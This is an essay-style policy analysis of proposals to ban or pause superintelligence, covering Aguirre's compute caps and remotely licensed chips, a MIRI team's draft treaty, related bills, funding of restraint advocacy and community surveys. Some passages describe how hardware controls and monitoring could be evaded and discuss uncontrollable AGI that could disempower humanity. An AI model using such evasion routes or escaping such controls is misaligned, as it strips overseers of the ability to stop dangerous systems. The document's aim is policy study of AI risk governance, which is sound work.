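He defined AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He thought the problem was the combination of all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable general system can be passive. He thought people could control systems like these, which he called "Tool AI", and use them for most of what they want from AI, such as better medicine and faster science.

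Aguirre's case for stopping depends less than MIRI's on whether alignment is hard. He also thought AGI was probably uncontrollable, but he argued that many dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A few companies might automate most work and take over much of the economy, and a country that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage might go to war.

Aguirre also disputed that AGI was inevitable. The only way developers know to make powerful general AI is to run enormous and expensive computations, so, he wrote, "there is a sense in which not doing them is easy". Bostrom had made an exception in 2002 for technologies that need large manufacturing plants, and Aguirre's plan uses that exception.

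Aguirre accepted that humanity might eventually choose to build some controllable form of AGI, but he wanted that choice to follow "deep scientific understanding" and a worldwide discussion. The statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in, are shorter versions of his. But the statement leaves out AGI, which makes it easier to sign. In the poll, 57% opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 64% for superhuman AI.

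Some signatories regretted that the statement did not call for a ban on AGI. One argued that anyone with a true AGI could make it superintelligent by adding hardware, so a ban only on superintelligence would come too late. Another reader also wanted AGI banned, but doubted that enough people would support that yet. Nate Soares of MIRI signed too, although he would have written a different statement.

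### Defining superintelligence before anyone builds it

Any law against superintelligence shares the British bill's problem of defining a system nobody can yet test. If the authorities wait until someone builds it, they may be too late to enforce the law.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from September 2026, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is much closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a court that read "broad range" generously might apply it to models already on sale. The British bill's definition avoids this particular problem.

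American officials' vocabulary made matters worse, because a ban on superintelligence sounds much more drastic if people use the word to mean AI in general. By November 2026, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* was using "SI" that way. President Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", apparently meaning the technology Americans already had.

Detailed designs therefore limit things that governments can measure, mainly computing power. The two most relevant are Aguirre's and an agreement drafted by MIRI's technical governance team. The team's paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

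| | Aguirre | MIRI's team |
|--|--|--|
| Prohibited | More than 10^27 operations in total | Training with more than 10^24 operations |
| Oversight below that limit | Companies report models above 10^25 operations | Authorities approve and monitor training above 10^22 operations |
| Running finished models | At most 10^20 operations per second | Allowed, with inspections |
| Control of chips | Mainly through features built into them | Governments find them and inspectors visit them |
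| Research | No general ban | Ban on research towards more capable general AI |

### Aguirre's caps and locked chips

Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay, sets out how governments could enforce his caps. Chips could report their location and refuse to connect to chips outside an approved group. They could also stop working unless a regulator kept renewing a licence, so the regulator could switch off a model by withholding the renewal. Phones already use similar features to reject unapproved software. He thought governments could enforce the caps without intrusive surveillance because only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips.

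The main weakness is that the caps are too high to stop AGI. Aguirre concedes that a limit on computing power would have to be quite low to prevent an AGI that could seriously disrupt society. He relies instead on liability for AGI, at least until regulators can license the most dangerous systems. Companies would be liable for any harm from systems that combined autonomy, generality and intelligence, even without proof of negligence, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges.

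Liability would deter an executive who fears an accident, but not one who is sure an accident won't happen. It would also be useless after an extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability can't replace regulation for risks on this scale, but he fears regulation may take too long.

### MIRI's limits on training and research

MIRI's team set its training limit a thousand times lower because nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, so nobody could legally train another model of that size, though people could keep using existing models.

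The draft also requires anyone whose AI chips are equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a widely used type, to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 operations per second and developers get half of that in practice, 16 of them would need roughly four years to reach the prohibited level. But they could pass the lower threshold, where training needs approval, in about two weeks, so small clusters could evade some of the monitoring.

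Better algorithms would change this quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, one chip could do what takes 16 today in about two and a half years, and a model trained at MIRI's limit would match one trained at Aguirre's in a little over six years. Some advances come all at once, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

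For this reason, the team would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. It expects only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the skills to do it. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods.

The research ban is the hardest part of the design to verify, because a researcher with a good idea may need none of the chips, buildings or electricity that a large training run requires. The team admits that its agreement would not be robust if someone found a way to build AI with far less computing power.

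The draft also lets a country own large, monitored data centres, which it could seize and use to train a dangerous model before others could react. Dismantling the chips and their factories might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. The team decided against this so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI.

Aguirre and MIRI's team also disagree about existing chips. Aguirre thinks current chips have the hardware for a first version of his controls. MIRI's team thinks remote controls are immature and easy to evade if inspectors don't know where the chips are, since an owner could refuse to update the software. The team also thinks the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Aguirre's controls might be enough for American companies, but two rival governments would probably insist on inspections.

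A conditional pause would be less burdensome than either design as long as the systems stayed safe. The MIRI team objects that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who can run it, which is far more intrusive than controlling training. That is a good reason to act early, though it doesn't establish how early.

### Countries that don't join

MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let others continue, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore lead the agreement and try to bring in everyone else.

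Members would offer security and access to AI for permitted uses. Countries that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, then economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That phrase could cover anything from sabotage to the air strikes Yudkowsky had proposed, but its vaguer wording doesn't make the decision to use force any easier.

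Exported chips would include Aguirre's controls, which might reduce the need for threats. But a country that made its own chips would have no reason to build in someone else's restrictions. Aguirre accepts that at least China and the United States would each have to decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

### The dispute over vague conditions

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, called the statement counterproductive. He thought people were endorsing a pleasant sentence whose practical consequences they wouldn't like. In his view, countries that failed to coordinate would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, while coordination would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power.

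Scott Alexander replied that a statement can first show how many people share a concern, and they can then work out a policy. He also asked why even Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is much easier to restrict.

Tegmark was right that a demand can come before its details. But a country that sets its minimum working age a year too low can correct the mistake later, whereas a ban on superintelligence with a small gap might fail completely. Ball was also right that the details would be less pleasant than the statement, since MIRI's draft ban on superintelligence would stop companies from training ordinary chatbots as large as those they were already selling.

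Ball also objected to the condition about safety. He didn't see how existing research could continue under it and said he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory, who had assumed the condition was there to please people like Ball. The condition would be hard to meet, though, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe without building one. Belrose had raised a similar difficulty about a pause.

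MIRI's team would consider lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers had spent years solving related problems, agreed on which methods work and set up a closely monitored international project. These conditions are more specific than "broad scientific consensus", though governments would still have to decide what counts as success.

The public condition is even less clear, because the statement doesn't say whether a majority would be enough or which countries' publics have to agree. In the poll, 30% of Americans said nobody should ever build superhuman AI. If strong buy-in meant 70% support and none of them changed their minds, every other American would have to support building it. Barnett's worry that a pause might become permanent therefore has some merit here. MIRI's team would accept a halt lasting decades, but it also thinks even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

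The team replies to concerns about concentrated power by arguing that continuing the race is more dangerous. Whoever controlled the first aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and the team thinks that could be as few as one to ten people. This argument is strong for readers who expect alignment to succeed, but the team itself expects it to fail, in which case nobody would control the system. The draft also concentrates power, since the United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and the team wants few parties to have a say in changing it. It suggests narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards.

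### What governments did

By late November 2026, no government had prohibited superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. On 23 September, he and Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, without the statement's conditions for lifting the ban. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules.

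A few AI company employees publicly supported the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on even milder rules.

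Alex Sobel's British bill would create new criminal offences, according to the legal news service Out-Law. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, and Sobel concedes that his bill might not produce such an agreement by itself. If even an American pause would delay superintelligence by only about six months, a British ban would delay it very little unless it led other countries to follow.

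Trump opposed any such agreement. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI" (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). Other leaders at the UN that week wanted to slow the race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required "practical solutions".

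In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries at a summit in Barbados to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he called for action against autonomous weapons, but doesn't mention any request to ban superintelligence.

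## Who paid for restraint advocacy

A few rich people provided most of the money for restraint advocacy, while the largest funder of AI safety work mainly paid for research and training. The Future of Life Institute, which organised both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition, spent $46.2 million in 2025. PauseAI, with groups in more than fifteen countries, had less than $600,000 to spend from its founding in 2023 until mid-2026.

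Nobody can give an exact total for spending on restraint advocacy. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI also make grants or do research, and their accounts don't separate that work from the advocacy, so their budgets are only an upper limit on what they spent on it.

### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's revenue in 2020 was about $480,000, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. In 2021 it was $549.5 million, mainly because of a gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He attached no conditions and has no part in the institute's decisions, according to the institute's *Finances*. The gift made the later campaigns possible, but he gave it two years before the pause letter, so it isn't evidence that he wanted them.

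The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million in 2022, as it made $372.7 million in grants and lost $150.8 million on its investments. In 2025 it received $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director, according to the institute's *Financial Statements*. All other donors together gave it about $37,000 that year. The institute says it covered its 2025 spending from funds that work as an endowment. It most likely moved much of Buterin's gift to the Lightcone Foundation in 2022 and now draws on that money, though the published figures don't list who received the 2022 grants.

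The institute's spending nearly tripled, from $16.3 million in 2023 to $46.2 million in 2025. It very probably spent $17.4 million in 2024. Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-compiled reference site, lists that figure without a year, but subtracting it from the site's 2024 revenue figure of $21.3 million leaves $3.9 million, which matches the rise in the institute's net assets that year.

In 2025 the institute gave $26.7 million to other charities and spent $17.6 million on its own programmes, including $5.8 million on marketing and communications. It also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, so it probably spent less than $17.6 million on restraint.

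The institute refuses money from Anthropic and every other AI company. But one of the institute's five directors, Jaan Tallinn, has donated to it and also led Anthropic's first funding round. The institute says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. It called for a ban on superintelligence despite his investment, though outsiders can't tell whether the investment affected smaller decisions.

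### MIRI's reserves

MIRI largely paid for its restraint advocacy with money it had received as an alignment research institute. It ran no fundraisers between 2019 and 2025, because it had received major donations in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back its research. At the end of 2024, MIRI expected to have $16 million, enough for just over two years. It didn't know how many of its old donors would support the new aim.

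About 350 people gave $1.8 million to MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). More than half of the donors were new, but MIRI raised only 57% of its $6 million target, and 71% of the direct donations arrived in the last week.

MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Moskovitz's gift was nearly three times what the whole fundraiser raised. MIRI can now plan several years ahead, but it depends heavily on Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic.

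### Tallinn, small donors and the campaign groups

Tallinn has given to AI safety for more than fifteen years and donated about $51 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, which ranks him second in the field after Open Philanthropy. He provides much of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 the fund recommended $34 million for 89 organisations, including about $29 million (86%) for work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Some of the AI money supported restraint, including the matching grant to MIRI, but most of it may have gone to other work.

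The campaign groups had a harder time raising money. Donations from individuals of about $400 to $10,000 each allowed Holly Elmore to leave her job and organise protests, according to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave her organisation, PauseAI US, several early "speculation grants" but nothing in its main round. In *AMA*, Elmore (2024) told donors that this had surprised her and that she had full funding only until the end of the year.

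PauseAI US survived. Grantable's *Pauseai Us* lists a $100,000 grant from Manifold for Charity for the period up to mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) announces another $200,000. The $200,000 is a large sum for PauseAI US but less than 0.5% of the institute's 2025 spending.

Some small donors had changed their minds about what would help. One wrote in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) that there was a "disturbingly high probability" that alignment research would not succeed before superintelligence arrived. The donor thought advocacy for a pause or slowdown was the most promising use of money. MIRI had changed its strategy for much the same reason.

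PauseAI, the international organisation, has had a Dutch charitable foundation since February 2024. According to PauseAI Global's *Legal Information*, the foundation's first accounts run until the end of 2025. In mid-2026 its leaders warned that their money would last only until October. They wanted $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned and $3.5 million to expand faster.

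ControlAI's budget is unknown. Its entry in the Bundestag lobby register lists donations as its main source of funds for 2025. Longterm Wiki reports that ControlAI was trying to raise £1 million around the end of that year and had disclosed no major funders. Pulse Augur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development* reports that Andrea Miotti later asked for $50 million a year, arguing that this would greatly improve the chances of an international ban within a few years.

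The table combines spending with individual grants, so its rows shouldn't be added up.

| Organisation | Year | Amount | Donor | Source |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 | $16.3 million spent | Mostly reserves; $4.9 million in new gifts | Future of Life Institute |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | About $17.4 million spent | Unknown | Longterm Wiki |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $46.2 million spent | Lightcone Foundation, probably from Buterin's gift | Future of Life Institute |
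| MIRI | 2023 | Between $5.4 million and $7.7 million spent | Reserves | MIRI |
| MIRI | 2024 | $5.6 million spent (projection) | Reserves | MIRI |
| MIRI | 2025 | $6.5–7 million spent (projection) | Reserves | MIRI |
| MIRI | December 2025 | $3.4 million raised | About 350 people; Survival and Flourishing Fund | MIRI |
| MIRI | Early 2026 | $12.9 million raised | Moskovitz; one anonymous donor | MIRI |
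| PauseAI | 2023 to mid-2026 | Under $600,000 in total | Unknown | Its own account |
| PauseAI US | 2024 | $100,000 received; total unknown | Manifold for Charity | Grantable |
| PauseAI US | Unknown; published 2026 | $200,000 received | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute |
| ControlAI | 2025 | Unknown | Donors it doesn't name | Bundestag lobby register |

### What American charity law allows

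Donors to an American charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the charity can't support candidates for office, and lobbying can't be a substantial part of its work. Most such charities can replace this vague test with a fixed limit on lobbying spending. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of their yearly charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. They can spend at most a quarter of this allowance on urging the public to contact legislators.

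A charity with MIRI's projected budget of $7 million could therefore spend $500,000 a year on lobbying. One the size of the Future of Life Institute could spend $1 million, the maximum for any charity with at least $17 million of charitable spending. The institute's federal lobbying filings total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. Disclosure law defines lobbying a little differently from tax law, but the institute seems to have been well within its limit.

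The law counts only attempts to influence particular legislation as lobbying, so a charity uses none of its lobbying allowance when it publishes a letter arguing that nobody should build superintelligence. Asking readers to write to Congress in support of Sanders's bill would use some of it.

Groups that want to lobby more can set up a 501(c)(4) organisation, which can lobby without limit but can't offer donors a tax deduction. ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) in the United States and a non-profit company in Britain. The Future of Life Institute has a separate 501(c)(4) arm, Future of Life Action and Research. These organisations find it harder to raise money because many foundations and charitable accounts give only to charities. Even PauseAI US, which is a charity, complained that its political work excluded it from many common sources of funding.

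### Why the largest funder mostly stayed away

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, advises donors. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In late 2024 its AI policy team said it was very uncertain about how large the risks were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. It had therefore mostly paid to train people and produce basic knowledge, and had funded less advocacy for specific measures. The team also said AI companies were creating enormous risks, and it wanted substantial regulation.

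The team also asked people not to read too much into a refusal to fund a group. Open Philanthropy had limited staff and money, and its past and present connections to AI companies were part of why other donors suited some groups better. Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some conservative policy advocacy.

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and is separate from the Lightcone Foundation, said in an interview that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024 (summarised in TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*). After that, he claimed, Open Philanthropy could support only projects that obviously posed little risk to that reputation. Habryka had earlier named MIRI among the groups Open Philanthropy would no longer fund. Protesters and people who predict extinction would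 be unlikely to qualify.

Another critic wrote that Open Philanthropy had tried to restrain people who wanted to warn policymakers plainly, because it considered them too inexperienced, though it had become less strict over time. The Center for AI Policy, Thomas Larsen's organisation during the 2023 debate on a pause, blamed its closure partly on funders who preferred research to advocacy and held advocacy to too high a standard. It also admitted hiring mistakes. Donors can reasonably refuse to fund an organisation that hires badly, so the closure is weak evidence that they were biased against its cause.

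Elmore made the most serious accusation. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that she now knew it served Anthropic's interests. Open Philanthropy did have ties to Anthropic through Moskovitz, who had invested in the company, and Holden Karnofsky, who had married its president. But she offered no direct evidence there that Anthropic's interests motivated the refusal, and Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about what would help could also explain it.

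That uncertainty doesn't fully explain its choices. Karnofsky publicly supported responsible scaling policies, which are also a specific measure, and critics said Open Philanthropy had steered many people towards working on them. It seems to have been more cautious about measures that companies disliked.

Moskovitz's gift in 2026 weakens the accusation, because MIRI wants governments to stop the work of companies like Anthropic. It also suggests that MIRI was no longer too controversial for him. But the gift came three years after Open Philanthropy turned Elmore down, so it can't settle why she was rejected.

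### Did the share rise, or only the total?

Together, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI spent $22–24 million in 2023 and about $53 million in 2025, or 2.2 to 2.5 times as much. Without the institute's grants and administration, the 2025 figure is about $24 million. MIRI's spending on restraint grew by more than its total budget did, because it moved existing money from alignment to restraint.

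Habryka once guessed that AI safety received about $400 million a year. If that was roughly right for 2025, these two organisations accounted for between 6% and 13% of the total. Restraint advocacy's share would be smaller, since both also did other work. Including PauseAI's budget would not change this result, but including ControlAI's might.

Whether the share had risen since 2023 depends on how fast the rest of the field grew. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, up by more than half from 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The share rose slightly if AI safety funding doubled between 2023 and 2025, but fell if it tripled.

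Restraint advocacy's share of funding probably fell in 2026. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work that year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, almost as much as it had directed to all causes combined in 2025. AI had been a minority of its work in late 2024. If that was still true in 2025, its giving to AI roughly doubled in a year, and restraint advocacy would have needed about $100 million to keep up. Moskovitz's $10 million for MIRI is about 1% of the Good Ventures money, and MIRI will spread it over several years. The share could have held steady only if the Future of Life Institute or ControlAI grew very quickly.

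Political spending on AI also grew quickly. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to oppose strict AI regulation. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that supports safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that, more than thirty times PauseAI's entire budget since 2023. Safeguards are a much milder aim than a pause, so most of the money opposing the industry's political funds didn't support restraint.

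Future donations may favour restraint even less. Before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cited an estimate that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Semafor called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to handle much of this money. Some of the new donors may sincerely want AI to slow down, as many laboratory employees said they did in July 2026. But until they sell their shares, a halt to frontier AI would destroy much of the wealth they plan to give away.

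## How far opinion in the community moved

Restraint advocacy grew after 2022 for at least three reasons. Some people changed their minds, others began to say openly what they had long believed, and new people joined who had never assumed that AGI was inevitable. Changed minds would mean that evidence or argument had persuaded people, but newcomers could increase advocacy even if no longtime member changed their opinion. To an outsider, all three look like one community changing its mind.

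Scott Alexander fairly clearly changed his mind. He mostly opposed campaigning against AI companies in 2022, but by 2026 he supported fighting for a pause "in theory". Other people had been holding back. Gretta Duleba of MIRI claimed in 2024 that many staff at more diplomatic organisations privately agreed with MIRI. A LessWrong commenter wrote in 2025 that, until two or three years earlier, "we" had mostly stayed away from governments for fear of military uses. At least one early advocate of a pause moved the other way and had become warier of it by 2026.

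### What the surveys asked

Four surveys come closest to measuring what the community thought about restraint, since individual cases can't show which kind of change was most common. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers alignment researchers the company recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Two matching polls from August 2025, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* on the EA Forum and *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* on LessWrong, asked users how far they would speed up or slow down AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers attendees of a small summit for leaders in the field.

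| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| AE Studio | 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Do you support "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development"? | More than 60% agreed |
| *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* | August 2025 | 39 EA Forum users | Where do you stand on a 21-step scale from speeding up superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI? | Never build AGI 13%; pause now 26%; pause after a trigger 21%; other regulation 31%; neutral 5%; speed up 5% |
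| *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* | August 2025 | About 30 LessWrong users | Do you agree with each of the same positions? | Strongest support for an immediate global pause |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | February 2026 | 58 summit attendees | Which fields, up to three, most need significantly more resources? | Advocacy, policy and governance near the top; technical safety research 15%, tenth of 14 |

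None of these surveys shows a trend, because no two of them put the same question to comparable people at different times. Ballan describes a longer series, the Effective Altruism Survey, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* The survey had about 1,850 respondents in 2024. It tracks how members rank causes, but someone can rank AI risk first and still oppose a pause.

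The 60% in AE Studio's survey isn't directly comparable to the 60% of EA Forum voters who chose some kind of pause or no AGI at all. The forum figure includes people who would pause only after a disaster or some other trigger, while AE Studio's includes people who wanted a slowdown but no pause. Cameron Berg, one of AE Studio's authors, conceded that his question couldn't separate these positions. He had wanted to know whether alignment researchers found AI's rapid progress acceptable, and most of those who answered evidently did not.

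The survey was voluntary, and AE Studio encouraged responses by donating $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. One respondent wasn't sure they qualified as an alignment researcher but wanted the money to go to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of funds. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, and that about 80% were receiving some funding for their alignment work. So the sample probably wasn't full of outsiders, though the survey may still have attracted people who felt strongly.

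In the EA Forum poll, 15 of the 39 voters (38%) wanted a pause now or no AGI ever. The poll was so small that even if they had been a random sample of forum users, the true figure could easily have been 15 points higher or lower. Voters also had to choose one position on the scale, although several were compatible. In the comments on *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, one voter who had chosen moderate regulation realised afterwards that they would also favour a pause after mass unemployment or a major disaster.

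Voters in the LessWrong poll could agree with as many positions as they liked, so their answers reveal more about the conditions under which they would support a pause. They strongly supported pausing after a disaster or if AI greatly accelerated its own development, and moderately supported shutting AI down for decades. They showed almost no support for one country pausing alone, and strongly opposed never building AGI. Only about 30 people voted, so the results are weak evidence about LessWrong as a whole. But they fit the community's old hopes for AGI, which are compatible with wanting a long delay.

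The leaders' survey shows more interest in politics than in technical work, but not what the leaders wanted from politics. "Advocacy" could mean asking for a treaty to halt AI or for mild reporting rules, and the survey had no category for a pause. One respondent said they would add one and give it "much more". The question was also about where additional resources would help most, so leaders who chose advocacy over technical research didn't necessarily think it was more important overall.

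A critic thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another reader asked whether the organisers had invited the strongest dissenters, such as Holly Elmore for the PauseAI activists and Yudkowsky for MIRI. One of the survey's organisers agreed that the summit selected for concern about existential risk but said the leaders' views varied widely. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%.

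### Newcomers and people who left

About 60% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed had worked on the subject for less than two years, so they had joined since roughly 2022, when the turn began. Their arrival could account for most of the support for a pause or slowdown, even if no established researcher changed position. One reader who filtered the published data found that about 75% of researchers who hadn't yet published a paper supported pausing or slowing, compared with about 55% of those who had.

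Having no publications isn't the same as being new, but the difference suggests that recruitment contributed to the change. The 55% figure means that restraint also had majority support among the more established researchers in the sample. AE Studio released the anonymous data, so anyone could compare the answers of veterans and newcomers, though that wouldn't show what the veterans had thought in 2021.

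Some people also left effective altruism. Elmore had been a leader in the movement for ten years, organising at Harvard and working at Rethink Priorities. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that she no longer considered herself an effective altruist. Surveys of effective altruists exclude supporters of restraint who have left, so they may understate how many of the people who were members in 2022 later came to favour a pause.

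Members are also poor judges of what other members think. AE Studio asked people to predict their community's answers as well as give their own. Alignment researchers wrongly expected most of their colleagues to think AGI would arrive within five years, and effective altruists overestimated how promising other effective altruists found work on AI risk. If people also misjudged support for a pause, an opinion that had been common for years could seem to spread suddenly once a few people stated it publicly.

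### Strategies that kept their support

In October 2025 Max Tegmark divided the AI safety community into people who wanted to race to superintelligence "safely" and people who didn't want to race to it at all. An EA Forum user who shared his post, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, placed most of effective altruism in the racing camp and no longer really identified with the movement for that reason. By contrast, only two of 39 voters in the forum poll two months earlier wanted to speed AI up. But the user was most concerned about where the movement's money, power and influence went, and the poll counted every voter equally, regardless of wealth or influence.

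Tegmark's division also leaves out people who want a global pause but work at an AI company until they get one, and such people seem to be common. Of the 27 people who answered a second question in the EA Forum poll, about 70% thought it acceptable to work at an AI laboratory in some capacity, and about half of that group accepted work on making AI more capable. LessWrong users approved of safety jobs even at the less careful laboratories, though not of investing in AI companies. AE Studio's researchers mostly disagreed that safety researchers should avoid any work that might advance capabilities.

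A researcher can consistently believe that everyone should stop and that one person's resignation would change nothing. But holding both views means that opinion moved further than behaviour did. One participant in a 2026 LessWrong discussion estimated, from his own spreadsheets, that Anthropic employed about 55% of the safety talent in effective altruism. He weighted people by how able he thought they were, so the figure is very subjective, and another participant doubted it.

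Alexander defended the decision to work inside the companies. He argued that without people who cared about safety, the leading developers would be xAI, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had a serious alignment team. The world would have gained a couple of years, but he thought these would be worthless because people would have recognized the danger equally late. Oliver Habryka replied that he wanted the political machinery for a long stop, and that a couple of years had never been the aim. He thought the 200 or more worried people who joined Anthropic could instead have drafted treaties, prepared material for Congress and explained the danger to the public. Neither could show what would have happened, but Habryka is right that a delay is more valuable if people use it to prepare for a stop.

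Another strategy was for democracies to take and keep the lead in AI. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its advantage to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He and the RAND Corporation called this an "entente".

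Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that if the United States and China raced to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". He thought racing was against American interests whatever one's view of China, because nobody knew how to control AGI. He wanted each country to hold its own companies to safety standards that would allow useful, controllable AI but exclude AGI. Each would do so for its own protection, so neither would have to trust the other.

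One reader asked Tegmark what would make him give up on cooperation and support the entente. Another thought racing could be reasonable for someone who expected to build AGI safely inside a closed laboratory, study it there, and then decide which treaties to seek. The disagreement is largely about whether the leading country could contain its first AGI. Winning the race would give it real choices if it could, but otherwise a two-year lead would mean that the disaster happens in a democracy two years earlier.

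But some versions of the entente include restraint. Amodei has also said that he wished there were five to ten years before AGI, and that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, slowing down would be a matter between him and Demis Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. On this view, a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time to work on safety. Alexander said that this was basically his position too, except that he would first try to negotiate with China. The plan works only if the leaders slow down once they are ahead, and American companies would still compete with each other even with a large lead over China.

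*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, rejected a voluntary pause as a way to manage competition between states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expected deterrence to work better, and called their version "mutual assured AI malfunction". Under it, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres.

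Katja Grace's invented payoffs from 2022 illustrate how such a threat might work. In her ordinary arms race, building costs 1 and a lone builder wins 10. If successful sabotage destroys the project, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of sabotage is below 90%. If the builder also believes that AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone, the expected prize falls from 10 to 2, and a 50% chance of sabotage is enough to deter the builder. So the threat has to be most reliable against governments that think AI is safe.

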